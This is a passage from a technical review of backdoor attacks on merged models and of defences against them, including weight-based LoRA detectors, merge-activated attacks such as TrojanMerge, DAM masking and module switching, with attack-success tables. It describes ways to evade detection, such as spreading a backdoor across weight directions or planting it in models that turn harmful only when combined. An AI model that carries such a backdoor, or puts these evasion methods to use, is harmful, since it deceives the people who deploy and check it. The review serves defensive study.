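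Fine-pruning removes neurons that contribute little on clean data, in the hope that the backdoor uses them. On BadMerging's models, it had lowered the attack success rate by at most about one point by the time accuracy fell below 50%.

### Two detectors that report success

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) reports 100% accuracy in detecting backdoored LoRA adapters without running the model. LoRA adapters are small files of added weights that people share in place of a whole fine-tuned model. An adapter's update to a weight matrix can be broken down into a few independent directions, each with its own strength. The researchers expected a backdoor to concentrate an unusual share of the strength in one direction, because it teaches the model a very simple rule, which is to give a particular output when the trigger appears.

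One detection method calculates five statistics for each of four matrices in one layer of an adapter, such as the strength of the strongest direction and its share of the total. A simple classifier learned which combinations were suspicious from 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters. It then correctly classified all 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

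The statistics that measure an update's size were the least useful, and those that describe its shape were much better. This may explain why comparisons of length and direction revealed so little in the attack papers.

The test was fairly easy, though. The new poisoned adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as those in the training set, and the new benign ones came from the same datasets. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 benign adapters, but with so small a sample the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag thousands of adapters on a hub that hosts hundreds of thousands. The team also assumes the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who did could try to spread the backdoor over more directions.

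*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows how fragile a weight-based score can be. Lelle put backdoors into adapters that turn a language model into a filter for malicious prompts, then scored each adapter by how much the size of its update varied across its parts. Lelle evaluated the score by its AUC, the probability that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance.

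The AUC was a perfect 1.0 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but it fell to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family and to 0.56 on a small Llama model, where other weight statistics still worked. The 7-billion result is imprecise because it comes from only four clean adapters. Still, it suggests that a defender has to recalibrate such a detector for each base model, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did.

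Lelle's other detector transferred better. It puts many phrases in front of the input and checks whether any of them changes the adapter's answers suspiciously. This can work without the exact trigger, because a backdoor often responds to similar phrases. An adapter whose trigger was "RFC 8472", a reference to an internet standard, also reacted to other RFC numbers. When none of the test phrases resembled the trigger, the detector still found 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. But with a longer trigger made of common words, one of the detector's two statistics failed completely.

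Neither detector has been tested on a backdoor built for merging. LoBAM would be worth testing because amplifying the backdoor might also amplify the pattern that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measure.

### Models that become harmful only when merged

Even a perfect detector of active backdoors would miss some attacks, because a backdoor may be inactive until the merge. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MergeBackdoor, an attack in which several models carry a backdoor that works only once they are combined. Its success rate was no better than random guessing before the merge and close to 100% afterwards. The experiments covered image classifiers, BERT and large language models on 12 datasets, and even well-informed detectors found nothing unusual in the separate models.

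*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojanMerge, an attack on safety training that needs no trigger. The attacker alters two models, and someone merges them. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests to which each model gave a harmful answer.

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, original | 3.1 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
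| First model, altered | 26.3 | 23.3 | 23.1 |
| Second model, original | 8.1 | 1.9 | 21.9 |
| Second model, altered | 29.0 | 3.1 | 26.2 |
| Merge of the originals | 1.9 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| Merge of the altered models | 71.9 | 81.0 | 85.4 |

Three of the six altered models gave harmful answers over 20 percentage points more often than the originals. The other three were about as safe as the originals, which is how Li and colleagues describe all six. Both Mistral models were among those three, but they lost about 15 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A defender with the original models for comparison would therefore have had grounds for suspicion in every pair, but someone who downloads an unfamiliar model usually doesn't have the original.

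The attack also requires both altered models to be merged together at similar weights. The merge-activated backdoor of Chen and colleagues, described in the previous section, needs only one malicious model.

Li and colleagues also tried a defence that uses safety data to choose the merging coefficients. It gave one model a coefficient close to 1 and the other close to 0. They count this as a failure because the result is hardly a merge. But the defence would have left the defender with roughly one of the altered models alone, which is far less harmful than the two combined.

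These attacks mean that a defender has to test the merged model as well as its parts. For TrojanMerge, a list of harmful requests would be enough, since the merged model answers most of them. MergeBackdoor is harder to find because its trigger is secret, and the detectors that missed BadMerging before the merge also missed it afterwards. A good result applies only to the merge that was tested, so anyone who later combines that model with another has to test the new model too.

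## Can a merging algorithm mask the parameters that carry a backdoor?

A merging algorithm can only partly mask the parameters that carry a backdoor. A defender who can't tell which model is malicious can still look for these parameters and return them to their base-model values during the merge. Defense-Aware Merging (DAM), which Yang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, does this with a mask over the task vectors. In the main experiments, the attack success rate (ASR) on the attacked tasks was 6 to 11 points lower with DAM than with the most accurate ordinary merge, but one backdoor still worked on more than 80% of triggered images.

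### Two masks over the task vectors

A mask is a list with one number between 0 and 1 for each parameter. DAM multiplies every task vector by the mask, entry by entry, before merging. A value of 1 keeps the fine-tuned change to a parameter, while 0 restores the base model's value. Restoring that value helps only if the base model is clean, which Yang and colleagues assume.

In the toy model from the first section, the task vectors were (0.8, 0.2) for A and (0.2, −0.6) for B. A mask of (1, 0) turns them into (0.8, 0) and (0.2, 0), so the second parameter returns to its base value whichever contributor was malicious. Because all the task vectors share the same mask, the defender doesn't need to identify the attacker, but masking a parameter also deletes every honest change to it.

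The DAM paper describes two masks. The task-shared mask, M₁, removes changes that make the tasks interfere with each other. It follows Concrete, an earlier merging method that learns such a mask to improve accuracy. The backdoor-detection mask, M₂, removes changes that seem to belong to a backdoor. A change survives only if both masks keep it.

Yang and colleagues set M₁ equal to M₂ in their implementation to make the problem easier to solve, so they train a single mask for both purposes. Each parameter has a score that starts at zero. The algorithm adds random noise to the score and squeezes the result between 0 and 1. A higher score makes the parameter more likely to keep its fine-tuned change. The algorithm then divides the masked task vectors by the mask's average value, so if the mask keeps half of the changes, those changes double in size. This rescaling preserves the models' skills,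 but it also enlarges any part of the backdoor that the mask has missed.

### The objective, step by step

DAM looks for the masks that make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ [ L(base + Σⱼ λⱼM₁τⱼ ; Dᵢ) + α × L(base + Σⱼ λⱼM₁M₂τⱼ ; Dᵢ + Δᵢ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| τⱼ, λⱼ | Task vector of model j and its merging coefficient |
| M₁, M₂ | The two masks |
| Dᵢ | Unlabelled test images for task i |
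| Δᵢ | A perturbation: one pattern that the algorithm adds to all images of task i |
| L | The entropy of the merged model's predictions on those images |
| α | The weight of the perturbed images; a higher value favours safety over accuracy |

Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one class and high when it spreads it across several. A defender can calculate entropy without knowing the correct answers. The first term of the sum rewards a merged model for being confident on clean images, and the second for being confident on perturbed images.

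Each round of training has four steps:

1. Apply the current mask to the task vectors and merge them.
2. Adjust the merging coefficients to lower the entropy on a batch of clean images from each task, as AdaMerging does, and merge again.
3. Start each perturbation at zero and move it one step in the direction that lowers the entropy on the perturbed images.
4. Adjust the mask's scores to lower the whole sum.

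The perturbation is supposed to stand in for the unknown trigger, so that step 4 can find the parameters that respond to it. But it is hard to see how this objective penalises a backdoor, because steps 3 and 4 both make the model more confident on perturbed images, whether or not its answers are right. A model that assigns every triggered image to the attacker's class with 99% probability has very low entropy, so it would do well on the second term. In adversarial training, the perturbation usually raises the loss and training then lowers it using correct labels, which DAM does not have.

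Yang and colleagues also prove that a set of best possible trade-offs between accuracy and safety exists, and argue that DAM converges to one of them. That argument assumes convex loss functions, which deep networks don't have, so it doesn't guarantee that DAM will reach one of these trade-offs in a real merge.

### Can a synthetic perturbation stand in for the trigger?

DAM assumes that a perturbation optimised against a backdoored model produces similar features to the real trigger, while one optimised against a clean model does not. Yang and colleagues take this assumption partly from *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023), which introduced SAU, a method for repairing single models. They add that very different triggers shift a model's features in a fairly uniform way, so one perturbation per task should be enough.

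If the premise is false, the mask removes parameters unrelated to the backdoor, so the merged model loses some accuracy and keeps the backdoor. This could easily happen with the inherent triggers described earlier, because the perturbation may find a weakness of the base model, which no mask over the task vectors can remove.

Zhu and colleagues warn of a substantial gap between adversarial examples and truly triggered ones. They didn't test DAM, but they tested SAU on merged CLIP models, which gives some idea of how far the premise holds. Against the LoRA attack LoBAM, SAU lowered the ASR from 86.1% to 7.3%. Against BadMerging, it lowered the ASR only from 98.4% to 63.0%, and average clean accuracy fell from 63.6% to 47.0%. When they strengthened BadMerging to resist their own defence, SAU left the ASR at 99.2%. So the premise seems to hold well enough to help against only some backdoors.

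A backdoor may also respond to many patterns besides the original trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) generated substitute triggers for backdoored image models, then fine-tuned the models to classify images with those triggers correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the ASR stayed above 95% for three of the attacks. The paper proposes that suppressing one substitute leaves the rest of the backdoor intact. DAM might cover more of the possible patterns because it generates a new perturbation in every round, but it takes only one small step to find each.

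Even with a perfect stand-in, a mask works only if the backdoor sits in parameters that the model can do without. Some evidence suggests that backdoors in CLIP are concentrated in particular parts of the network. In *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, He, Zhang and colleagues found that triggers confined to a patch mainly affect the attention heads, which relate different areas of an image to each other. Triggers spread over the whole image mainly affect the layers between the attention heads. But an attacker can try to leave fewer traces, and according to *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), BadMerging minimises its signature in the weights to survive merging.

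### Results on six image tasks

Yang and colleagues tested DAM on the six-task CLIP merges described earlier, with backdoors made by TrojViT. In one merge, the two satellite-image models (RESISC45 and EuroSAT) had backdoors. In the other, the models for handwritten digits (MNIST) and cars had them too. The table gives the percentages for clean accuracy over all six tasks, ASR on the attacked tasks, and ASR over all six. It uses the versions of AdaMerging and Concrete that fit a separate coefficient for each layer.

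| Method | Two backdoored: accuracy | ASR, attacked tasks | ASR, all tasks | Four backdoored: accuracy | ASR, attacked tasks | ASR, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.46 | 93.08 | 53.82 | 71.94 | 75.54 | 68.88 |
| Fisher merging | 76.32 | 59.59 | 38.89 | 73.31 | 67.59 | 64.14 |
| AdaMerging | 85.47 | 73.19 | 37.08 | 85.60 | 41.60 | 40.70 |
| Concrete | 85.93 | 70.83 | 37.66 | 86.59 | 44.51 | 44.83 |
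| DAM | 85.23 | 64.47 | 35.77 | 85.86 | 33.95 | 36.06 |
| Separate clean models | 91.19 | 33.24 | 24.78 | 91.19 | 22.41 | 24.78 |

Yang and colleagues mainly compare DAM with Concrete, the most accurate ordinary merge. With two backdoored models, DAM lowers the six-task ASR by 1.9 points and accuracy by 0.7 points. The change in accuracy varies by task, falling from 74.95% to 69.26% on cars but rising slightly on both satellite tasks. With four backdoored models, DAM lowers the ASR by 8.8 points and accuracy again by 0.7 points.

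AdaMerging is a stronger baseline than Concrete, with a lower six-task ASR in both merges. DAM's ASR is 1.3 points lower than AdaMerging's with two backdoored models and 4.6 points lower with four. Switching from plain averaging to AdaMerging lowers the ASR by 17 and 28 points, respectively. Most of DAM's protection therefore comes from fitting a coefficient for each layer, which people who merge models might do anyway to improve accuracy.

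The six-task average also understates how well the attacks still work. With two backdoored models, four of the six tasks have no backdoor of their own, and their lower ASRs pull the average down. On EuroSAT, DAM's ASR is 85.56%, compared with 95.67% for Concrete, a difference that would hardly matter to an attacker targeting that task. Fisher merging did better than DAM on the two attacked tasks but greatly reduced accuracy.

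DAM's average ASR on the attacked tasks is lower with four backdoored models than with two because the average now includes MNIST and Cars, where the backdoors were much easier to remove. On EuroSAT, the ASR is still 82.63%.

Results in other settings were similar. On a larger version of CLIP, with the satellite models backdoored, DAM had a lower six-task ASR than Concrete (20.11% against 23.76%) and lower accuracy (92.26% against 93.35%). When the RESISC45 backdoor used BadViT, a different attack, DAM lowered the ASR from 35.49% to 31.24%.

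### How much of each backdoor is left?

The table repeats the earlier comparison for AdaMerging and DAM, between merges in which the task's own model was clean and merges in which it was backdoored, to separate the effect of the backdoors from other errors. All figures are ASRs in percent, and a range covers several merges.

| Task | AdaMerging, own model clean | AdaMerging, own model backdoored | DAM, own model clean | DAM, own model backdoored |
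|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESISC45 | 12.0–13.3 | 52.3–54.9 | 10.1–14.0 | 32.3–43.4 |
| EuroSAT | 59.2–60.8 | 91.5–92.3 | 39.5–57.5 | 82.6–85.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 38.2–54.3 | 62.4 | 34.6–57.6 | 57.6 |
| MNIST | 13.1–16.0 | 19.0–19.7 | 14.6–14.8 | 17.8–18.5 |
| Cars | 0.8–1.0 | 1.8–2.2 | 0.8–1.0 | 1.1–2.4 |
| DTD (textures) | 22.7–23.4 | 28.8–29.6 | 18.1–23.0 | 24.2–24.3 |

Very little of the backdoor survives DAM on MNIST, cars and textures, but AdaMerging had already removed most of it. The best evidence that DAM's mask helps comes from RESISC45, where DAM lowers the ASR by about 16 points when the model is backdoored and barely changes it when the model is clean, so the mask must be weakening the backdoor. The backdoor still raises the ASR by 20 to 30 points, however. Comparing DAM's ASR of 43.4% with the 42.1% of a separate clean model would wrongly suggest that the backdoor had gone.

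On EuroSAT, DAM lowers the ASR by about 8 points with a backdoored model and by about 9 with a clean one, although a single merge accounts for most of the 9-point drop. The improvement may have little to do with the backdoor, since DAM could have just made the merged model less sensitive to this trigger.

### What the second mask contributes

Yang and colleagues also ran DAM with one or both masks switched off:

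| Masks in use | Two backdoored: accuracy | ASR | Four backdoored: accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 85.23 | 35.77 | 85.86 | 36.06 |
| Interference mask only | 85.93 | 37.66 | 86.59 | 44.83 |
| Backdoor mask only | 80.25 | 37.04 | 80.15 | 40.12 |
| Neither | 85.47 | 37.08 | 85.61 | 40.71 |

Compared with no mask, the backdoor mask alone leaves the ASR practically unchanged and lowers accuracy by more than five points. The interference mask alone raises the ASR, and only the combination helps. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the backdoor mask locates the backdoor's parameters, because it should then have some effect on the ASR by itself. The paper gives one figure for each merge and no margin of error, so a gain of one or two points could partly be chance. The gain with four backdoored models is more convincing.

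### Comparisons with averaging and with repair after merging

Yang and colleagues compared DAM with the averaging defence of Arora and colleagues by adding a second, clean model for each attacked task. With two backdoored models, the six-task ASR was 29.51% for averaging and 24.52% for DAM. With four, it was 33.58% for averaging and 27.11% for DAM. DAM was also more accurate, by 2 points with two backdoored models and 5.7 points with four.

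The extra clean models mattered more than the choice between DAM and averaging. They lowered DAM's ASR from 35.77% to 24.52%, about the same as separate clean models. Averaging with the extra models also had a lower ASR than DAM without them. A defender who can find a second model for each task should therefore include it, with or without a mask. This fits the earlier finding that partners trained for the same task give the best protection.

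The other comparison is with methods that repair a model after the merge. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes suspicious neurons, AWM masks individual weights, and SAU retrains the model on adversarial examples. All three need labelled images, while DAM needs only unlabelled ones. DAM took 35 minutes on one graphics processor, and merging followed by repair took 44 to 49 minutes.

DAM beat all three repair methods in the main experiments, but they were weak baselines. With two backdoored models, they did not reduce the ASR. Their six-task ASRs were between 37.11% and 37.28%, compared with 37.08% for AdaMerging without any repair. SAU did better with four backdoored models, where its ASR on the attacked tasks was 38.91%, about five points above DAM's.

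### The test against BadMerging

Yang and colleagues also report that DAM withstands BadMerging. When they attacked the same two merges with BadMerging, the six-task ASR rose only from 35.77% to 36.35% with two backdoored models, and from 36.06% to 37.11% with four.

This test is much weaker evidence than it seems. The merges already contained TrojViT backdoors, so the ASR on some tasks had little room to rise. If BadMerging had targeted EuroSAT and succeeded on every image, the six-task average would have risen by only 2.4 points, because the ASR on that task was already 85.56%. The paper doesn't specify which task BadMerging attacked or whether the ASR includes images with BadMerging's own trigger. If it includes only images with TrojViT's triggers, the test didn't measure BadMerging's success.

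If the average did include BadMerging's trigger on a task that had been clean, the result would be encouraging, because a fully successful attack on cars, for example, would have raised the average by about 16 points. A simpler experiment would settle this by merging one BadMerging model with five clean ones and measuring the ASR on the target task with and without DAM. Ordinary merges of that kind had ASRs of about 97% or more.

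No other group seems to have published such a test, or any independent results for DAM. The experiments also don't include an attacker who knows about DAM.

### Shrinking suspicious blocks in image generators

The closest successor, *DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), works on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. A backdoored diffusion model produces an image the attacker chose, such as a particular picture of a hat, when the initial noise contains the trigger. The paper describes DAM as the nearest existing method but reports no results for it, because DAM relies on a classifier's predictions, which diffusion models don't make.

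DiffSafeMerge divides each contributed update into blocks that correspond to parts of the network and gives each block a risk score. It removes one block at a time and measures how the output changes, both for ordinary noisy images and for images with added noise, patches, overlays or textures. It repeats this at three merging ratios. A block gets a high score if the added patterns amplify its effect and that effect keeps the same direction across the ratios. The score is lower if the model needs the block to denoise clean images.

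The algorithm then shrinks the risky blocks towards the base model. It tries five strengths and picks the strongest that raises the error on a few clean images by no more than 2%. It doesn't give the removed share to the other contributor, because that contributor might also be malicious. When the team did so in one test, the attack success rate went back to 100%.

Plain averaging alone reduced the ASR to zero in 10 of the 14 merges tested, each of which combined two models at equal weights. In three others, all attacked with a version of BadMerging, the ASR after averaging was between 48% and 100%, and in the last it was 0.2%. DiffSafeMerge lowered it to zero in all four. The controls for one of the BadMerging merges suggest a simpler explanation for why this result looks much better than DAM's. FID measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better.

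| What happened to the updates | ASR | FID without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100 | 435.4 |
| DiffSafeMerge | 0 | 57.1 |
| Shrinking randomly chosen blocks (three draws) | 0 | 56.0–94.6 |
| Shrinking everything equally | 0 | 51.7 |
| Discarding both updates and using the base model | 0 | 52.4 |

Shrinking everything equally, which amounts to using a smaller merging coefficient, removed the backdoor as well as shrinking by risk score did and gave slightly better images. Ordinary dilution was therefore enough in this case, and the risk scores added nothing. The result depended on the amount of shrinkage. DiffSafeMerge left the ASR at 100% at half strength and at 0.7% at three-quarters strength. The team acknowledges that its scoring isn't the only way to reach an ASR of zero.

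The base model alone also produced better images than the DiffSafeMerge merge. The contributed models added so little in this test that the test can't show whether the method preserves useful skills. On one set of face images, plain averaging had already removed the backdoor with an FID of 248, and DiffSafeMerge produced worse images, with an FID of 340.

The method can also be fragile. It worked with four or eight clean calibration images, but with 16 the ASR was 100%. It did withstand an attacker who trained the backdoor to get a low risk score. That is encouraging, but if equal shrinkage is enough, a low score helps the attacker little. A backdoor trained to survive small merging coefficients would be a harder test.

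### Selecting layers and directions in language models

Related methods for language models mostly aim to preserve a model's safety training rather than remove backdoors. Fine-tuning can weaken this training even when nobody intends it to. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, 2025) merges a fine-tuned model with a safer one only in layers selected by cosine similarity. In tests on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2 7B, which didn't involve backdoors, this reduced harmful answers with little loss of performance on mathematics and medical questions.

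*Plato's Form* (2026) cleans backdoors from a single suspect model rather than a merge. It breaks the update to each weight matrix into independent directions, compares each direction with an estimated backdoor pattern, and suppresses the ones that match. A backdoor spread over thousands of parameters may still form a single strong direction, so this method could catch some backdoors that a parameter-by-parameter mask would miss. A defender could apply it to every contributed model before merging.

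Directions may not separate harmful changes from useful ones either. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe (2026) looked for directions specific to safety in five open language models and found that safety was closely entangled with the models' general learning. The study concerns safety training, and a backdoor may be easier to isolate because it teaches a much narrower rule. But if a backdoor is entangled with a model's skills in the same way, any mask strong enough to remove it will also remove some of those skills.

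## Does exchanging parts of models work better than averaging them?

Exchanging parts of models removes more of a backdoor than averaging does when the defender has only two models, but hardly more when there are three. Exchanging replaces whole parts of one model with the corresponding parts of another. The Module-Switching Defense (MSD), from *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, takes about half of the parts from each of two models. On pairs of backdoored film-review classifiers, it left a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 32%, compared with 40% for averaging. A related method, Guided Module Substitution (GMS), brings the ASR close to the clean-model baseline, but it works best when the defender has some of the poisoned training data, and it usually lowers accuracy by a few points.

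### Why an exchange might break a backdoor

A transformer processes its input in layers. Each layer contains six large weight matrices. Four are in the attention part, which relates words to each other, and two are in the feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Both methods treat each matrix as a module, so RoBERTa-large, with 24 layers, has 144 modules.

Suppose an early module in a backdoored model produces a signal when the input contains "cf", and a later module responds to that signal by raising the score of the target class. Averaging this model with a clean one weakens both steps but keeps them connected, so a faint backdoor effect remains. Taking the early module from one model and the later module from the other breaks this connection. Ordinary skills should survive the exchange better than the backdoor does, because both models share a base and have learned the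 same task.

Exchanging modules can also work with two backdoored models, as long as their backdoors depend on different modules. For each module separately, an exchange gives one model a merging coefficient of 1 and the other a coefficient of 0.

### What the two-layer theorem proves

The MSD paper supports this idea with a theorem about a network with two layers and no nonlinear steps. For an input x, the base model's output is W₂W₁x. Fine-tuning changes the layers by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂. If we ignore the product of the two changes, the output changes by W₂ΔW₁x + ΔW₂W₁x, where the first term comes from the change to layer one and the second from the change to layer two.

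For two fine-tuned models, A and B, let a and b be the differences in output due to layers one and two:

a = W₂(ΔW₁ᴬ − ΔW₁ᴮ)x

b = (ΔW₂ᴬ − ΔW₂ᴮ)W₁x

The outputs of A and B differ by a + b. The averaged model's output lies halfway between them, ½‖a + b‖ from each, so its distances from the two add up to ‖a + b‖.

Suppose models A and B differ by a in layer one and by b in layer two. A switched model with layer one from A and layer two from B is ‖b‖ away from A and ‖a‖ away from B, for a total distance of ‖a‖ + ‖b‖. The averaged model's total distance is ‖a + b‖, which is never greater than ‖a‖ + ‖b‖ by the triangle inequality. The switched model is therefore at least as far from its sources in total as the averaged model.

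The team takes this as evidence that switching suppresses backdoors better, but a model can be far from its sources and still have a backdoor. In an invented example, the trigger adds 12 points to the target class's score through model A's first layer and subtracts 2 through its second, for a total of 10. Model B doesn't respond to the trigger.

| Model | Points the trigger adds | Distance from A | Distance from B | Total distance |
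|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Layer one from A, layer two from B | 12 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Layer one from B, layer two from A | −2 | 12 | 2 | 14 |

Both switched models have a total distance of 14, although one has no working backdoor and the other has a stronger one than model A. Their totals are always equal because each is ‖a‖ + ‖b‖. The theorem therefore gives no basis for choosing the better of the two, though the paper uses it to justify that choice.

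The average effect of the two switched models also always equals the effect of the averaged model, as 12 and −2 average to 5 here. In this linear setting, switching only redistributes the backdoor between two candidates, so a defender gains only by picking the one with the weaker backdoor.

The derivation leaves out the term that contains the broken path, ΔW₂ΔW₁x, which is the effect of the change in the second layer on the change in the first layer's output. Averaging keeps a quarter of model A's version of this term, while switching removes it. The team omits the term because it was less than 4% of the size of the other two terms in RoBERTa-large's attention matrices. But that figure describes whole matrices, and a backdoor needs a strong response to only a few inputs, so the term could matter more when the trigger is present.

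The team also simulated 1,000 pairs of two-layer networks, with and without nonlinear steps. The switched networks ended up further from the backdoor's direction than the averaged ones. However, the "backdoor" in these simulations was a set of random numbers rather than a learned response to a trigger.

### How MSD chooses the modules

MSD represents an exchange as a table that assigns each module to one of the source models. With two models and 144 modules there are 2¹⁴⁴ possible tables, so MSD scores them by rules and searches for a good one.

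A table loses points when connected modules come from the same model. Modules count as connected if they are neighbours within a layer, are in consecutive layers, or are linked by a residual connection, which carries a module's output past the layers that follow it. The penalty for residual connections halves with each extra layer of distance between the modules. A table also loses points for using one model more than the other and gains points for varied layers.

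An evolutionary search starts from random tables, repeatedly makes small changes to good ones, and keeps those with the highest scores. For two models, the search takes 2.6 hours on a desktop processor. The score depends only on the architecture, so a defender needs just one search per architecture. Each merge then takes 16 seconds. The team also reused the RoBERTa-large table for BERT-large and DeBERTa-large. The drawback is that the table breaks up connections in general, without any information about where the backdoor is.

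Each table gives two candidates, since either model can take either role. The defender chooses between them with 20 to 50 clean examples per class:

1. For each class, adjust a random input until the model assigns it to that class. Do this for both source models and for their average.
2. Compare the model's internal features for this artificial input with its features for clean examples of other classes. The class with the largest difference is the suspected target.
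3. Run clean examples of the other classes through both candidates. Keep the candidate whose features are least similar to those of the averaged model's artificial input for the suspected class.

The second step is based on the idea that a backdoored model relies on unusual features to recognise its target class. The whole selection takes less than a minute.

### Results for pairs of text classifiers

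The main experiments merge two RoBERTa-large models trained on the same dataset. For backdoored models, 20% of that data is poisoned. The table gives the ASR on SST-2 in percent, averaged over the two triggers when both models have a backdoor.

| Merged models | Clean-model baseline | Averaging | TIES | DARE | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words + inserted sentence | 3.2 | 31.9 | 52.9 | 47.1 | 22.0 |
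| Rare words + synonyms | 8.5 | 62.2 | 77.1 | 61.4 | 40.4 |
| Rare words + sentence structure | 10.3 | 46.4 | 63.6 | 41.9 | 34.1 |
| Inserted sentence + synonyms | 7.5 | 29.2 | 50.3 | 37.9 | 25.8 |
| Inserted sentence + sentence structure | 9.4 | 20.5 | 38.3 | 33.9 | 19.4 |
| Synonyms + sentence structure | 14.7 | 51.1 | 66.8 | 55.5 | 52.9 |
| Clean + rare words | 4.1 | 39.3 | 69.2 | 43.2 | 12.2 |
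| Clean + inserted sentence | 2.2 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Clean + synonyms | 12.8 | 43.3 | 60.7 | 72.3 | 39.0 |
| Clean + sentence structure | 16.5 | 24.9 | 30.0 | 38.2 | 25.5 |

MSD did better than averaging in eight of the ten merges and slightly worse in two, and clean accuracy was about 96% throughout. Its largest gains were all in merges involving the rare-word backdoor. But that backdoor still worked on 37% to 42% of triggered reviews whenever the other model also had a backdoor, so a defender could not safely use those merged models.

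For the six pairs of backdoored models, selecting between candidates reduced the ASR more than the exchange itself did, roughly as the two-layer example would suggest. Averaging left an ASR of 40.2%. The candidates that MSD selected had a mean ASR of 32.4%, and the rejected ones had 41.9%. Picking a candidate at random would have given 37.2%, only three points better than averaging, and selection lowered this by nearly five more points. MSD picked the better candidate in four of the six pairs, and in the other two the rejected candidate was only slightly better.

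Some evidence also supports the idea of a broken path. Dropping the rule about consecutive layers raised the ASR by between 10 and 25 points in all three pairs tested. Dropping the rule about neighbours within a layer had mixed effects, and in one pair it lowered the ASR from 34.1% to 23.4%. The overall score is only a rough guide to safety. Three full searches produced tables with similar scores, but using them on the first pair in the table above left ASRs of 22.0%, 23.5% and 30.0%, the last barely better than averaging.

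On other datasets, MSD's advantage over averaging was smaller or less consistent. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The figures are averages over the same ten kinds of merge.

| Dataset | Clean-model baseline | Averaging | TIES | DARE | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.9 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 43.6 | 27.5 |
| MNLI | 22.1 | 49.2 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
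| AG News | 1.0 | 47.6 | 79.0 | 35.3 | 38.7 |

TIES did worse than averaging in all 30 merges, as it had in the two-model fingerprint tests. In the six-model merges of Arora and colleagues, however, the two methods were about equal.

DARE had the lowest average on AG News, but its results were erratic. After a merge of the inserted-sentence and synonym models, one backdoor worked on 99.6% of inputs and the other on 1.2%, as if the merged model were almost entirely one of its sources. This helped the defender when one source was clean, and DARE beat MSD in all four such merges on AG News, but a defender who doesn't know which model is clean can't count on that.

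The share of poisoned data mattered a great deal. The next table averages three SST-2 pairs, each combining the rare-word backdoor with another one.

| Share of training data poisoned | Averaging | MSD |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46.9 | 32.2 |
| 10% | 50.1 | 42.2 |
| 1% | 45.4 | 46.4 |

The paper describes MSD as consistently better at all three poisoning rates, but MSD's advantage halves at 10% and disappears at 1%. The attacker chooses the rate, and a low rate also makes the poisoned examples harder to find.

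### Image classifiers and merges of three models

Averaging two models already works fairly well on images, so MSD has less room for improvement. Across ten merges of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the mean ASR was 18.2% with averaging and 13.3% with MSD, compared with a clean-model baseline of 9.5%. Most of the difference came from a few merges. The largest improvement was for BadNets merged with PhysicalBA, an attack whose trigger is meant to work as a physical object. The ASR for that merge was 39.5% with averaging and 18.5% with MSD. The two backdoors had almost identical ASRs under every merging method, so the attacks may use much the same trigger.

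On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, MSD lowered the ASR for the same two attacks to 38.7%, from 47.2% with averaging, but it also lowered accuracy to 84.8%, from 88.5%. Averaging had made the merged model more accurate than its source models, and MSD lost that benefit. On ResNets, an older kind of image network, the two methods' ASRs were within about a point of each other.

With three text models, each carrying a different backdoor, the mean attack success rate (ASR) over four combinations was 14.3% for averaging and 13.8% for module switching (MSD). Adding a third backdoored model to an average therefore lowers ASR far more than switching modules between two models does. MSD is mainly useful to a defender who can't find a third model.

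### Collusion and attackers who know the table

If the earlier dilution argument is right, averaging should be a weaker defence when several models carry the same backdoor. The MSD paper tested this by merging four SST-2 models, with each of two backdoors present in two of them.

| Backdoors, two models each | Averaging four models | MSD with four models | MSD with one model of each |
|---|---|---|---|
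| Rare words, inserted sentence | 31.9 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| Rare words, synonyms | 62.2 | 55.7 | 40.4 |
| Rare words, sentence structure | 46.4 | 33.3 | 34.1 |

Averaging four models did no better than averaging two, because each backdoor still had half the total weight. MSD kept its advantage, though it became smaller for the second pair.

The attack success rates for averaging match the two-model results to the decimal, which suggests that the colluding models were exact copies. If so, the test is easier than it looks, because taking modules from two identical models is the same as taking them from one, and the four-model exchange is equivalent to an exchange between two. A real attacker would probably train the colluding models separately, since a defender could spot identical files immediately.

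Exchanging parts cannot help if every source model has learned the same response to the same trigger. In a milder case, where two models had the same rare-word trigger but opposite target classes, MSD lowered the average ASR from 40.2% to 27.4%.

An attacker who knows the table can train the backdoor into only the modules that the defender will keep. The team built such a model and merged it with an inserted-sentence model, using two tables that the attacker didn't know. The average ASR was 14.3% with one table and 31.5% with the other, compared with 34.5% for averaging. They don't report what happens when the defender uses the table that the attacker prepared for. That case matters most for anyone who downloads a published table to avoid the search. A defender should therefore run a new search and keep the result secret.

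Keeping the table secret wouldn't help against an attacker who prepares for many tables at once, for example by randomly exchanging modules while training the backdoor. The team didn't test such an attack.

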